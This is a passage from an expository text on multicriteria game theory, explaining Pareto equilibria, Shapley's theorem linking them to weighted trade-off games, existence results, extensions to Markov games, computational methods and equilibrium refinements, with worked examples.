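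This works because the agents are good at different things. Near $(0,0)$, a small increase $\delta$ in $\mu_1$ raises $R_1$ by a fraction of about $\delta/2$ and lowers $R_2$ by about $\delta/3$. An equal decrease in $\mu_2$ lowers $R_1$ by about $\delta/3$ and raises $R_2$ by about $2\delta/3$. Each move alone is a trade-off, but together they raise both returns.

When all players receive the same vector, as here, every jointly Pareto optimal profile is a Pareto equilibrium, since any improvement one player could make alone would benefit the whole team. Joint optimality is therefore the more demanding condition in a team. But a team's designer may find no stable behaviour among the jointly optimal profiles if each player has her own utility function. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, searched a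 small two-player team game over a grid of strategies, with each player's utility function applied to average payoffs. When both players used weighted sums, at least one Nash equilibrium was always jointly optimal. When both used weighted products, some combinations of weights gave no jointly optimal Nash equilibrium.

The name is confusing for a second reason. *Pareto Equilibria for Bimatrix Games* (Borm, Jansen and colleagues, 1993) studies two-player games in which each player has a single payoff number, and finds that the set of Pareto equilibria is similar in structure to the set of Nash equilibria. In Shapley's sense the two sets would be identical in such games, so the term must have another meaning there. Results about those equilibria don't transfer to games with vector payoffs.

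### What the definition implies about an undecided player

A profile is a Pareto equilibrium if, given what the others do, no player has an alternative that she would prefer whatever her priorities. A player may still want to deviate once she has settled her priorities. Suppose one musician always comes in the evening and the other always in the morning. The evening player's payoffs in freshness and quiet are (0,1), and she could get (1,0) by coming in the morning. If she decides that freshness matters more to her than quiet, she will switch, and the equilibrium will no longer hold.

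Suppose each player has a utility function, unknown to the analyst, that rises whenever her payoff vector improves in the Pareto sense. If she is maximising it, no alternative can Pareto dominate what she has, because that alternative would have higher utility. So whatever the players' priorities are, the resulting Nash equilibria are also Pareto equilibria. Ismaili concludes that Pareto equilibria cover the outcomes of a game even when preferences are unknown, uncertain or inconsistent.

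That claim is too generous to the classical definition with mixed strategies. It holds if each player values her average payoffs, but the baker who has to bake today rightly chooses an order that the definition excludes. The definition also excludes some behaviour that comes from inconsistent preferences. In the game with T, M and B, suppose player one cares only about the first criterion on half the days and only about the second on the others. She will play M half the time and B half the time, and each choice will make sense on its day, but her average will be (0.4,0.4), which T beats on both criteria. Ismaili's revised definition admits this behaviour because it allows any mixture of undominated pure actions, so his conclusion fits his own concept better than Shapley's.

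Part of the case for Nash equilibrium rests on axioms, and most of it carries over to Pareto equilibrium. The main axiom, consistency, requires that if some players commit to their equilibrium strategies and drop out, the remaining players' strategies form an equilibrium of the smaller game. *Axiomatizations of Pareto Equilibria in Multicriteria Games* (1997) extends two characterisations of Nash equilibrium to Pareto equilibrium directly, but a third needs an additional axiom. In ordinary games, the third establishes that Nash equilibrium is the only consistent rule that always yields an answer and makes a lone player maximise her payoff. With vector payoffs, Pareto equilibrium is not the only rule that meets the corresponding conditions. For example, a rule that weights all criteria equally and accepts only the Nash equilibria of the resulting ordinary game is consistent, always yields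 an answer and never has a lone player choose a dominated strategy, but it accepts fewer profiles than Pareto equilibrium.

The usual complaint about Pareto equilibrium is that almost any strategy profile qualifies. Wang and colleagues call it potentially ill-posed as a criterion for training cooperative agents, since a profile fails only if some agent, by changing its own strategy alone, can improve one objective without worsening another. In their example, every profile is a Pareto equilibrium. The complaint seems right for a designer who controls all the agents, because she can change several strategies at once, while the definition considers only changes by a single agent.

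It has less force when the players act separately. Rigby answered that a vector payoff already leaves unsettled some questions that a modeller needs to settle, so nobody should be disappointed when the theory gives no sharp solution. He added that the equilibria need not cover most of the possible profiles, even in small games, and that knowing them limits the range over which anyone has to argue about weights. In the rehearsal-room game they cover a quarter of the square of all pairs $(p,q)$. That is enough to make the testable prediction that, if both musicians care about their averages, they will both turn up in the evening less than a quarter of the time, whichever of the two payoffs each values more.

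## Why weighted sums find every Pareto equilibrium

Rigby's analysts guessed several weightings of delay against losses and solved the ordinary game that each guess produced. Shapley's theorem, which many papers cite under the names of Shapley and Rigby, supports this method more than Rigby's note suggests. In a finite game, any positive weights on all the criteria lead to a Pareto equilibrium, and every Pareto equilibrium comes from some such weights. However, finding them all can require giving the two sides different weights, which analysts looking for a single correct exchange rate never try.

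Replacing a payoff vector by a weighted sum of its entries goes by the name of linear scalarisation. Give player $i$ a weight $w_{ik}\ge 0$ on each of her criteria, with at least one weight above zero, and replace her vector $u_i(a)$ by the number

$$w_i\cdot u_i(a)=\sum_{k} w_{ik}\,u_{ik}(a).$$

Taking a weighted sum of each player's payoffs gives an ordinary game with one payoff per player, called the trade-off game for those weights. Multiplying all of a player's weights by the same positive number doesn't change her best replies, so we can let each player's weights sum to 1. Since expectation is linear, player $i$'s expected payoff in the trade-off game at a mixed profile $x$ is $w_i\cdot u_i(x)$.

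**Theorem (Shapley).** In a finite game with vector payoffs, a profile is

- a weak Pareto equilibrium if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game for some weights that are non-negative and, for each player, not all zero;
- a Pareto equilibrium if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game for some weights that are all positive.

### From weights to equilibria

To prove the "if" half, let $x$ be a Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game, and let $d$ be the change in player $i$'s expected payoff vector when she deviates. Then $w_i\cdot d\le 0$. If all her weights are positive, $d$ cannot be a Pareto improvement, because otherwise no term $w_{ik}d_k$ would be negative and at least one would be positive, making $w_i\cdot d$ positive. In the weak case, her weights are nonnegative and at least one is positive, so $d$ cannot improve every criterion, for the same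 reason.

If some weights are zero, a Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game may not be a Pareto equilibrium of the original game. If the musicians with their own soundproof rooms put all their weight on quiet, each gets the same weighted payoff from every booking. Both coming in the evening is then a Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game, but only a weak Pareto equilibrium of the original. *Distribution-Valued Games* states the theorem for Pareto equilibria with non-negative weights, but with those weights it is correct only for weak Pareto equilibria.

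For any positive weights, Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of the trade-off game, which is also a Pareto equilibrium of the original game, so a Pareto equilibrium exists. Mixtures of admissible replies need not be admissible, but this argument avoids that problem because the best replies for fixed weights form a convex set, as in any ordinary game. In the game with T, M and B, where player one expects $(0.6,0.6)$, $(0.8,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$, M is best when the first criterion has weight at least 3/4 and B when it has weight at most 1/4. No weights make M and B best at the same time, so their inadmissible mixtures are never best replies.

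Some games have Pareto equilibria in pure strategies for a similar reason. Patrone, Pusillo and Tijs (2007), in *Multicriteria games and potentials*, study finite games with a vector potential, which is a table $P$ with one vector for each combination of actions. Whenever a player changes her action alone, her payoff vector changes by exactly as much as $P$ does. They pick a combination where the entries of $P$ have the largest sum. It is a Pareto equilibrium because any player who could make a Pareto improvement there would raise the sum further. The rehearsal-room game has such a potential, equal to $(0,0)$ if both musicians come in the evening, $(1,1)$ if they come at different times and $(2,0)$ if both come in the morning. The sums are 0, 2 and 2, and the combinations with sum 2 are the three pure Pareto equilibria.

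A Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies also exists in every game where players move one after another and see every earlier move. *On Pareto equilibria in vector-valued extensive form games* (2003) shows that at least one such equilibrium remains a Pareto equilibrium from every later position. With positive weights, the usual procedure of solving the last moves first and working backwards finds one.

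### From equilibria back to weights

For the converse, we start with a Pareto equilibrium $x$ and look for the weights. For any one player, let $S$ be the set of payoff vectors she can attain against the others' strategies in $x$, and let $v$ be her payoff vector at $x$.

Suppose first that $x$ is a weak Pareto equilibrium. Let $U$ be the set of all vectors that strictly dominate $v$. Since $S$ and $U$ are convex and disjoint, some hyperplane separates them, so there is a vector $w\neq 0$ with $w\cdot s\le w\cdot u$ for every $s$ in $S$ and $u$ in $U$. Since $U$ contains points arbitrarily close to $v$, $w\cdot s\le w\cdot v$ for every $s$ in $S$. No entry of $w$ is negative, since otherwise raising the matching entry of $u$ would make $w\cdot u$ arbitrarily low and violate the first inequality. So $w$ is a valid set of weights, and the player's strategy is a best reply under it. The same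 argument for every player completes the proof.

The weights found in this way may include zeros, so Pareto equilibria need a more careful choice of hyperplane. Shapley made it as follows.

1. Extend $S$ to a larger set $E$ by adding every vector that some member of $S$ matches or beats on every criterion. This creates no new undominated points, and since $S$ is a polytope, $E$ has flat faces.
2. Let $F$ be the smallest face of $E$ that contains $v$. It may be a corner, an edge or something larger, and $v$ lies in its interior (a corner counts as its own interior).
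3. Choose a hyperplane that touches $E$ along $F$ and nowhere else, and let $w$ be its outward normal. Then $w\cdot e\le w\cdot v$ for every $e$ in $E$, with equality only on $F$.
4. Lower the $k$th entry of $v$ by 1 and call the result $a$. It belongs to $E$, and $w\cdot a=w\cdot v-w_k$, so $w_k$ is not negative.
5. If $w_k$ were 0, $a$ would lie on $F$. Because $v$ is in the interior of $F$, we could go from $a$ to $v$ and slightly beyond without leaving $F$. But the points beyond $v$ are higher on criterion $k$ and equal on the rest, so they dominate $v$, and then some member of $S$ dominates it too. That contradicts the assumption that $x$ is a Pareto equilibrium, so every weight is positive.

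Lin and colleagues prove the same step with Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear inequalities has no solution. They look for weights, all at least 1, that satisfy $w\cdot(c-v)\le 0$ for every corner $c$ of the attainable set. If no such weights existed, the lemma would yield a weighted average of the corners that dominates $v$. This version is useful in practice because there are finitely many inequalities, so any linear programming package can find the weights.

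Both proofs involve only one player at a time, so they hold for any number of players, whether or not the players have the same criteria or conflicting interests. Shapley proved the theorem for two players with opposed interests and remarked that a similar result holds without the opposition. Borm, Tijs and van den Aarssen developed the concept further in a 1988 paper. Borm and colleagues restate the theorem as a lemma that a strategy is a weakly admissible reply exactly when it is a best reply for some choice of the player's weights.

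### Why the proof needs flat faces

If the attainable set is round, the hyperplane in step 3 may not exist. Shapley gives the sphere as an example in a footnote, and Lin and colleagues use the disk of all vectors with $u_1^2+u_2^2\le 1$. The point $(1,0)$ is undominated, because every other point of the disk has a smaller first entry. But the only weights that make it best are $(1,0)$, which give the second criterion zero weight.

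Suppose the player moves a little way up the circle from $(1,0)$. At a height of 0.1 she has lost 0.005 on the first criterion, so she gains about 20 units on the second for each unit lost. At a height of 0.01 she gains about 200. The rate grows without limit as she approaches $(1,0)$, so any positive weight on the second criterion makes some move away from that point worthwhile. At the corner of a polygon, each edge has a fixed slope, so the rate has a maximum that suitable weights can match.

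Zhao's cap on the ratio of gains to losses is this same condition. If a reply is best for some positive weights, any deviation that gains $g$ on criterion $k$ must lose at least $w_k g/\big((K-1)w_j\big)$ on some other criterion $j$, because otherwise the weighted losses could not offset the weighted gain. Every admissible reply in a finite game is best for some positive weights, so every one has such a cap.

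### Recovering the weights in the rehearsal-room game

Let $w$ be the row player's weight on freshness and $1-w$ her weight on quiet. If the column player books the morning with probability $q$, moving from evening to morning changes the row player's vector by $(1,1-2q)$ and her weighted payoff by

$$w+(1-w)(1-2q).$$

This is zero when $w=1-\frac{1}{2q}$. If $q=3/4$, a weight of 1/3 on freshness makes her indifferent, since the morning is worth $\frac13\cdot1+\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac12$ and the evening is worth $\frac23\cdot\frac34=\frac12$. The profile with $p=q=3/4$ is therefore the mixed Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game in which both musicians count quiet twice as much as freshness.

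As $q$ falls to 1/2, the weight on freshness falls to 0, which is why the profile with $p=q=1/2$ is only a weak Pareto equilibrium. The weights are often not unique, as the following profiles show.

| Row player's probability of A | Column player's probability of A | Row player's weight on freshness | Column player's weight on freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 4/9 | 1/6 |
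| 1 | 0.3 | any | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | at most 1/2 | any |

In the second line, the musician who comes more often in the evening puts more weight on freshness, which looks backwards but is normal for mixed equilibria. A player who randomises has to be indifferent between her options, and that depends on the other player's behaviour. The column player comes in the morning so often (0.9) that the row player needs a fairly high weight on freshness to be willing to come then.

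These weights describe only the rate at which a player would trade one payoff for another near the payoffs she already has. Suppose a musician values her average payoffs by their product, freshness times quiet. Against $q=3/4$ her vector is $(p,\,3/4-p/2)$, and the product is largest at $p=3/4$, so two such musicians are in equilibrium at $p=q=3/4$. At her payoffs $(3/4,3/8)$, an extra unit of quiet raises the product twice as fast as an extra unit of freshness, so her weights in the theorem are 1/3 for freshness and 2/3 for quiet. But she strictly prefers $p=3/4$ to every other probability, whereas a player who really had those weights would be indifferent among them all.

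### Why two players need different weights

For existence, one set of weights will do for everybody. To find all equilibria it will not, and the simplest example is a game in which one player wants every entry to rise and the other wants every entry to fall:

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first action** | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| **Row player: second action** | (0,0) | (0,1) |

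Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first actions. The row player's two actions give her $(q,0)$ and $(0,1-q)$. If $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, no mixture of these vectors dominates another, so every $p$ is an admissible reply. The column player compares $(p,0)$ with $(0,1-p)$ and wants small entries, so every $q$ is admissible for him when $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Every interior profile is therefore a Pareto equilibrium.

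No profile on the edge of the square is a Pareto equilibrium. If the column player always takes his first action, the row player does best to always take her first action. He then switches to his second action, she switches to her second, and he switches back to his first. All the edge profiles are still weak equilibria, because each of these moves improves only one of the two entries in the moving player's payoff.

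If both players use the same weights, $w$ on the first entry and $1-w$ on the second, the vector game becomes an ordinary zero-sum game with $w$ and $1-w$ on the diagonal. The row player is indifferent when $wq=(1-w)(1-q)$, so $q=1-w$, and the column player is indifferent when $p=1-w$. Common weights therefore give only the profiles with $p=q$, which form a diagonal of the square.

The remaining equilibria appear when the row player puts weight $1-q$ on the first entry and the column player puts weight $1-p$. For $p=1/4$ and $q=2/3$, these weights are 1/3 and 3/4. The row player then gets 1/3 and 2/3 on the diagonal, while the column player gets $-3/4$ and $-1/4$. As Shapley pointed out, the weights have turned a zero-sum vector game into an ordinary game that is not zero-sum. An analyst who converts delay into losses at one rate for both sides will miss any equilibrium that depends on the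 sides seeing the rate differently. That could easily happen in Rigby's problem, since neither side knows the rate.

The different weights make computation harder. A linear program solves an ordinary zero-sum game, but Lin and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum is PPAD-hard, even with a single stage. Computer scientists take this as evidence that no fast general method exists.

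An analyst doesn't have to go through the weights one set at a time. Nishizaki, in *Nondominated equilibrium solutions of multiobjective two-person nonzero-sum games*, reviews conditions that the operations researcher Corley derived for a Pareto equilibrium, in which the weights are parameters, and then formulates an optimisation problem in which the weights are unknowns along with the strategies. Let $A_w$ and $B_{w'}$ be the matrices of the two players' weighted payoffs. The problem is to choose $x$, $y$, positive weights $w$ and $w'$, and two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so as to maximise

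$$x^{\top}A_w\,y+x^{\top}B_{w'}\,y-\alpha-\beta,$$

subject to no action of player one earning more than $\alpha$ against $y$ and no action of player two earning more than $\beta$ against $x$. A mixed strategy can't earn more than the best action, so the total never exceeds 0. It reaches 0 exactly when both strategies are best replies for the chosen weights, and the solutions are therefore the Pareto equilibria.

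Nishizaki also covers players with partial opinions, whose preferences are given by a cone $C$ of changes they don't consider a loss. The weights must then give every change in $C$ a positive value. If both musicians are sure that a unit of freshness is worth at least a unit of quiet, $C$ contains $(1,-1)$, so the weight on freshness must be above 1/2. Coming in the morning is then better for each musician whatever the other does, so the only remaining equilibrium is for both to always come in the morning.

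### Infinitely many strategies

Prices, quantities and routes often vary continuously, and the attainable set may then have a curved boundary. Shapley noted that the theorem for weak equilibria stays the same, because its proof uses only convexity, but that the theorem for Pareto equilibria becomes more complicated.

The difficulty arises in ordinary economics. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. Each firm cares about profit and sales revenue. If its rival makes 3 units, a firm that makes $y$ units has a profit of $(6-y)y$, which is largest at $y=3$, and a revenue of $(9-y)y$, which is largest at $y=4.5$. All outputs from 3 to 4.5 are undominated. A firm that puts weight $b$ on profit and $1-b$ on revenue chooses $y=(9-3b)/2$, as if it paid only a fraction $b$ of its costs.

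With positive weights, this gives every output strictly between 3 and 4.5, but neither endpoint. When both firms make 3 units, each earns the highest profit it can against the other, which is the textbook equilibrium for firms that care only about profit. It is also a Pareto equilibrium here, because a firm that changes its output lowers its profit. No positive weights give this equilibrium, but a weight of 1 on profit and 0 on revenue does. Since 3 is then the only best output, it is admissible despite the zero weight. In general, a reply that is the unique best one for some non-negative weights is admissible.

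Sophie Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* also covers this case, by completing preferences. A completion ranks every pair of outcomes and keeps every ranking the player already had. Bade showed that the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are exactly the Nash equilibria of the games we get by completing the players' preferences. A sum of profit and sales with positive weights is one completion. Another compares profit first and uses sales only to break ties, and under it both firms choose 3 units. If concave functions can represent each player's criteria, as with the two firms, a simple linear procedure generates the completed games. This extends the results of Shapley and Aumann beyond finite games.

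The general version of the theorem also explains why so many profiles qualify, because it allows any completion of each player's preferences, and the completions can differ between players.

Existence is easier to extend than the characterisation, because it needs only one set of weights. S. Y. Wang published general existence theorems in the early 1990s, including one in *Existence of a Pareto equilibrium* (1994). Yu and Yuan (1998) proved others in two ways, with fixed points and with an inequality due to Ky Fan. *Existence of Pareto Equilibria for Multiobjective Games Without Compactness* (Shiraishi and Kuroiwa, 2013) quotes a version of the Yu–Yuan theorem that assumes each player's strategy set is convex and compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded). The theorem also assumes that, for some choice of weights, the weighted payoff satisfies mild continuity conditions and is never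 lower between two of a player's own strategies than at the worse of the two. Checking this last condition for each criterion separately isn't enough, because two functions with one peak each can add up to a function with two peaks. Under these assumptions the game has a weak Pareto equilibrium, and if the weights are positive it has a Pareto equilibrium.

Without compactness there may be no equilibrium. Patrone and colleagues let two players each choose a number strictly between 0 and 1, with payoffs $(x_1,x_1^2)$ for the first and $(x_2,x_2^3)$ for the second. Both of a player's payoffs rise with that player's number, and there is no largest number below 1, so each player can always do better. The game still has approximate equilibria, because if both numbers are close enough to 1, neither player can raise either payoff by more than a given small amount.

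Shiraishi and Kuroiwa replace compactness with a condition for strategy sets that are closed but may be unbounded. They solve the game inside larger and larger balls around the origin. Their condition applies when these solutions move off to infinity. It requires, roughly, that for some solution in the sequence there is a combination of strategies nearer to the origin. Each player must be able to switch alone to their own strategy in that combination without losing on any criterion. Some solution inside a ball is then an equilibrium of the whole game. The result does not cover the game where players choose numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because its strategy sets are not closed.

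### Games played in several steps

At each step of a Markov game, the current state and the players' actions determine the players' payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy specifies how she randomises over actions at each step in each state. Lin and colleagues extended Shapley's theorem to finite Markov games with vector payoffs and a fixed number of steps, where the old argument fails.

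Suppose a player first decides whether to enter a building. If she stays out, she gets $(0,0)$, and if she enters, she can turn left for $(1,0)$ or right for $(0,1)$. If she enters with probability $g$ and then turns left with probability $l$, her expected payoff is $(gl,\,g(1-l))$. The policy $g=l=1$ yields $(1,0)$ and $g=l=0$ yields $(0,0)$. Averaging the two policies gives $g=l=1/2$, which yields $(1/4,1/4)$ rather than the average of their payoffs, $(1/2,0)$. Payoffs are no longer linear in the player's probabilities, so we can't conclude directly that her attainable set is a polytope.

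A change of variables shows that it is one all the same. We can describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability, at each step, of being in each state and taking each action there. In the example, these are the probabilities $e$ of entering, $\ell$ of entering and turning left, and $r$ of entering and turning right, with $\ell+r=e\le 1$. The expected vector is $(\ell,r)$, which is linear in the new variables, and the attainable set is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

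The same argument works in the general case. With the other players' policies fixed, one player's occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of finitely many linear equations, which require that all the probability starts in the initial state and that the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of leaving it by some action. Every solution comes from a policy, which we recover by dividing the probability of being in a state and taking an action by the probability of being in that state. So the occupancy measures form a polytope, and since expected payoffs are linear in them, the attainable set is a polytope too. The rest of Shapley's argument then applies, and the Pareto equilibria are again the Nash equilibria of the trade-off games with positive weights.

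We can prove existence by working backwards. For any positive weights, we solve the ordinary game at each state of the last step, add the resulting values to the payoffs one step earlier, and repeat until we reach the start.

### A gap of zero

An algorithm that approaches an equilibrium in small steps needs a measure of its distance from one. For ordinary games the usual measure is the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by deviating. Lin and colleagues examine a natural counterpart for vector payoffs, the Pareto-Nash gap. For a deviation that changes a player's payoff vector by $d$, we take the smallest weighted gain $w\cdot d$ over all positive weights $w$ that sum to 1, or the limit if there is no smallest. The gap is the largest such value over all players and deviations.

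Every Pareto equilibrium has a gap of zero, but a profile with a gap of zero may be only a weak equilibrium. One example is the profile in which both musicians book the morning with probability 1/2. A musician who always booked the morning instead would gain $(1/2,0)$. Her weighted gain is half her weight on freshness, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap is zero. For any gain vector $d$, the limit is the smallest entry of $d$, so the gap is positive only when some deviation improves every criterion. The profiles with a gap of zero are therefore exactly the weak Pareto equilibria.

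Lin and colleagues describe a linear program that tests whether a profile is a Pareto equilibrium. For each player, it maximises the sum of gains across criteria, considering only deviations that make no criterion worse. The profile is a Pareto equilibrium exactly when this maximum is zero for every player. For the two musicians at 1/2 the maximum is 1/2, so that profile is not a Pareto equilibrium.

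The gap is still useful because it never exceeds the Nash gap of any trade-off game. An approximate Nash equilibrium for any weights is therefore an approximate weak Pareto equilibrium. In every numerical test on structured and random games, the gap was at most the Nash gap, and it was zero up to rounding when the trade-off games were solved exactly.

Lin and colleagues also use the fact that the payoff vectors and the movements between states don't depend on anyone's weights. Their algorithm first explores a game without any weights, then computes an approximate equilibrium for any weights chosen later. In four two-player test environments, a simplified version reached hard-to-find rewards in 30 to 48 percent of training episodes, while methods without its exploration bonus reached them in fewer than 0.05 percent. It also ended closer to equilibrium than all of the alternatives. The advantage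 disappeared when the rewards were easy to reach.

A solver that gives a correct answer for every set of weights may still miss some equilibria, because it usually returns only one for each set. If both musicians put weight 1/3 on freshness, their trade-off game has three equilibria: a mixed one at $p=q=3/4$ and two pure ones in which one musician comes in the morning and the other in the evening. A solver that returned a pure equilibrium for these weights would never find the mixed one, because no other weights lead to it.

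## How large the set of Pareto equilibria is, and attempts to narrow it

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost every finite game with a single payoff per player in each outcome has an odd, and therefore finite, number of Nash equilibria. Some of these games have infinitely many, such as a game in which every payoff is 0, but almost any small change to the payoffs leaves only finitely many. Games with vector payoffs, even very small ones, can have infinitely many Pareto equilibria that remain infinite in number after any small change to the payoffs.

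A player with a single payoff randomises only if she is indifferent between the actions she mixes, and this condition fixes her opponent's probabilities. In the café game, each café randomises only if its rival opens with probability exactly 3/4. A player with two criteria only has to be indifferent under some weighting of them, and different weightings require different probabilities from her opponent. So a musician may randomise whenever the other comes in the morning more than half the time. Roughly, each free weight adds a dimension to the set of equilibria, up to the dimension of the space of strategy profiles. The two musicians have one free weight each, and their equilibria fill a two-dimensional region.

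### Small changes in payoffs and in weights

De Marco and Morgan (2009), in *On Multicriteria Games with Uncountable Sets of Equilibria*, give a simple example of a game with uncountably many equilibria. Player one gets (1,0) from action T and (0,1) from action B, whatever player two does. Player two has one criterion and gets 1 if she plays L against T or R against B, and 0 otherwise. All of player one's strategies are admissible, so a profile is an equilibrium whenever player two plays a best reply, which is L if T is more likely than B, R if T is less likely, and any strategy if the two are equally likely. The game therefore has an equilibrium for every probability of T.

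If all the payoffs change slightly, player one's two vectors remain incomparable and player two's switching point moves a little away from 1/2, so there is still a continuum of equilibria. Each equilibrium of the original game also has an equilibrium of the changed game close to it, a property game theorists call being essential. Essentiality is a demanding requirement in ordinary games, but every equilibrium here satisfies it.

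Slightly different weights can still give very different equilibria. If player one puts a weight of 0.51 on the first criterion, the only equilibrium is T against L, and if the weight is 0.49, it is B against R. All other equilibria require a weight of exactly 1/2. An analyst who guessed the weight, as Rigby's group had to, could predict the wrong strategy for both players because of an error in the second decimal place.

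### Flat pieces and a curve

In an ordinary two-player game, the Nash equilibria form a finite union of polytopes, so even an infinite set of them can be described by listing the corners of each polytope. To see why they form such a union, let $I$ be a set of player one's actions and $J$ a set of player two's. The strategies of player two against which every mixture of $I$ is a best reply are defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so they form a polytope, and the same holds with the players exchanged. The profiles in which each player mixes only within her own set and makes every mixture of the other's set a best reply are equilibria, and they also form a polytope. There are finitely many pairs $I$ and $J$, and together they yield every equilibrium.

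Borm, Vermeulen and Voorneveld (2003), in *The structure of Pareto equilibria of two-person multicriteria games*, examined whether this picture holds for weak Pareto equilibria. The decomposition still holds because of Shapley's theorem. If a strategy that uses every action in $J$ is best for some weights, all mixtures of actions in $J$ are best for the same weights and hence weakly admissible. But the sets of opposing strategies need no longer be polytopes.

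The game with T, M and B, in which a mixture of two admissible replies can be inadmissible, is their counterexample. Player two gets 0 everywhere, so only player one's replies matter. If player two plays L, C and R with probabilities $l$, $c$ and $r$, player one expects $(l,l)$ from T, $(4c,0)$ from M and $(0,4r)$ from B. When all three probabilities are positive, every mixture of T, M and B is admissible only if the three vectors lie on one line, which requires

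$$l\,(c+r)=4cr.$$

This equation is quadratic. Two of its solutions are $(l,c,r)=(8/17,6/17,3/17)$ and $(8/17,3/17,6/17)$. Halfway between them, T is worth $(8/17,8/17)$ while a coin toss between M and B is worth $(9/17,9/17)$, so T is no longer admissible. The solutions lie on a curve that is not a finite union of polytopes.

The classical result, that the equilibrium set is a finite union of polytopes, does hold if one player has only two pure strategies. Her attainable set is then a line segment, so a mixture can strictly dominate one of her actions only if the other action does. An action is therefore weakly admissible if it does at least as well as the other on at least one criterion, and each criterion gives one linear inequality. The conditions for the opponent's replies may be polynomial, but their only variable is the probability she gives to her first action, and polynomial inequalities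 cut a line segment into finitely many intervals and points. In the rehearsal-room game, for example, the weak Pareto equilibria form a square and two line segments. Borm and colleagues give explicit inequalities for all the polytopes when the player with more pure strategies has just one criterion. Otherwise they prove that the polytopes exist without constructing them.

### Computing the set

Shapley's theorem suggests solving a trade-off game for each combination of weights, but the number of games grows quickly. With three criteria per player and weights in steps of 0.1, each player has 66 possible combinations, which makes 4,356 games for two players and about 19 million for four.

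The sweep also misses equilibria. In the rehearsal-room game, a sweep over positive weights in steps of 0.1 finds only sixteen of the infinitely many equilibria in which both musicians randomise, even with a solver that returns every equilibrium of each trade-off game. In the game of De Marco and Morgan, a sweep that skips the weight 1/2 finds only two of the equilibria.

Lozovanu, Solomon and Zelikovsky proposed a method based on weighted sums in 2005. Somasundaram and Baras (2009), in *Pareto Nash Replies for Multi-Objective Games*, object that it provides no way to construct the weights. Their procedure uses the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, to move along the undominated part of one player's attainable set and record suitable weights at each stop. The list of weights is finite because the attainable set is a polytope, which has finitely many faces.

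However, a finite list is enough only while the opponents' strategies stay fixed. A weight of 1/3 on freshness gives all of a musician's admissible replies to $q=3/4$, but every other $q$ between 1/2 and 1 needs a different weight. Their test for equilibrium is also flawed because it considers only pure deviations. For instance, it would accept an action worth $(2,2)$ even when a coin toss between actions worth $(1,4)$ and $(4,1)$ dominates it.

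Nishizaki's optimisation problem avoids the sweep by treating the weights as unknowns. Fixing them in advance would yield only some of the Pareto equilibria. With the weights free, however, the objective contains products of three unknowns (a weight and one probability from each player), so a solver can easily stop at a local optimum. The analyst can tell when this happens because the objective is then below 0. Each run still produces only one equilibrium.

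For games with several moves, Nishizaki describes a version that avoids listing every pure strategy. If chance selects one of ten situations and a player has two options in each, she has 1,024 pure strategies but only 21 sequences of her own moves, counting the empty one. The method assigns a probability to each sequence. This keeps expected payoffs linear, as occupancy measures do in Markov games, so the optimisation problem carries over.

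### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Refinements are stricter definitions that discard some equilibria. The best known is perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced for ordinary games in 1975. Suppose two people each decide whether to press a button, and each gets 1 if both press and 0 otherwise. If neither presses, nobody gains by pressing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other person presses by mistake, pressing is better. Selten's definition rules out such equilibria. A profile is perfect only if it is the limit of profiles in which players use all their actions, but the probability of using actions that are not best replies shrinks to zero.

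For games with vector payoffs, van Megen and colleagues replaced the best replies with a set of actions whose mixtures are all weakly admissible. They proved that every multicriteria game has a perfect equilibrium in this sense. They also found that Shapley's correspondence does not extend to perfect equilibria. Every perfect equilibrium of a trade-off game is perfect in the vector game, but a vector game can have perfect equilibria that are not perfect in any of its trade-off games.

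A vector game can have perfect equilibria that are not perfect in any trade-off game, where the weights on the criteria are fixed. Suppose T gives player one $(1,0)$ against L and $(2,0)$ against R, B gives her $(0,1)$ against both, and player two always prefers L. T and B are never comparable, so any mixture of them, played against L, is a perfect equilibrium of the vector game. In a trade-off game, player one mixes against L only if her weights are equal, and then the slightest chance of R makes T strictly better, so only T is perfect. In the vector game, she can offset each small chance of R by putting slightly less weight on the first criterion.

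Requiring equilibria to be perfect often doesn't narrow the set. Every equilibrium is perfect in De Marco and Morgan's game, and also in a second example where player one has three actions. Because the definition of perfectness uses strict dominance, the equilibrium in which the musicians with soundproof rooms both come in the evening for no benefit is also perfect.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, another refinement for ordinary games, adds that worse mistakes should be much rarer than milder ones. With several criteria it may be unclear which of two mistakes is worse, so *On Properness and Protectiveness in Two-Person Multicriteria Games* (Quant, Borm and colleagues, 2008) defines three versions. Two of them sort a player's actions into levels. The first level contains every action that belongs to some set whose mixtures are all weakly admissible. Removing these actions and repeating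 the procedure with the rest gives the later levels.

In their example, player one has five actions, with payoffs $(2,3)$, $(0,3)$, $(6,0)$, $(3,2)$ and $(2,1)$ whatever player two does. The first three actions form the first level, the fourth is the second level and the fifth is the third. Player two has four actions and one criterion. Her first action is best if player one plays the fourth or fifth action by mistake much more rarely than the other three. Each of her other actions gains from one of those two mistakes.

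| Version | When one mistake must be much rarer than another | Existence | Actions player two can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect equilibrium only | never | proved | all four |
| Pure domination | the other action is better on every criterion | proved | first three |
| Level domination | a mixture of actions from the level above matches or beats it on every criterion, and the other action is in the same admissible set as that mixture | conjectured | first two |
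| Level | the other action is in the level above | conjectured | first |

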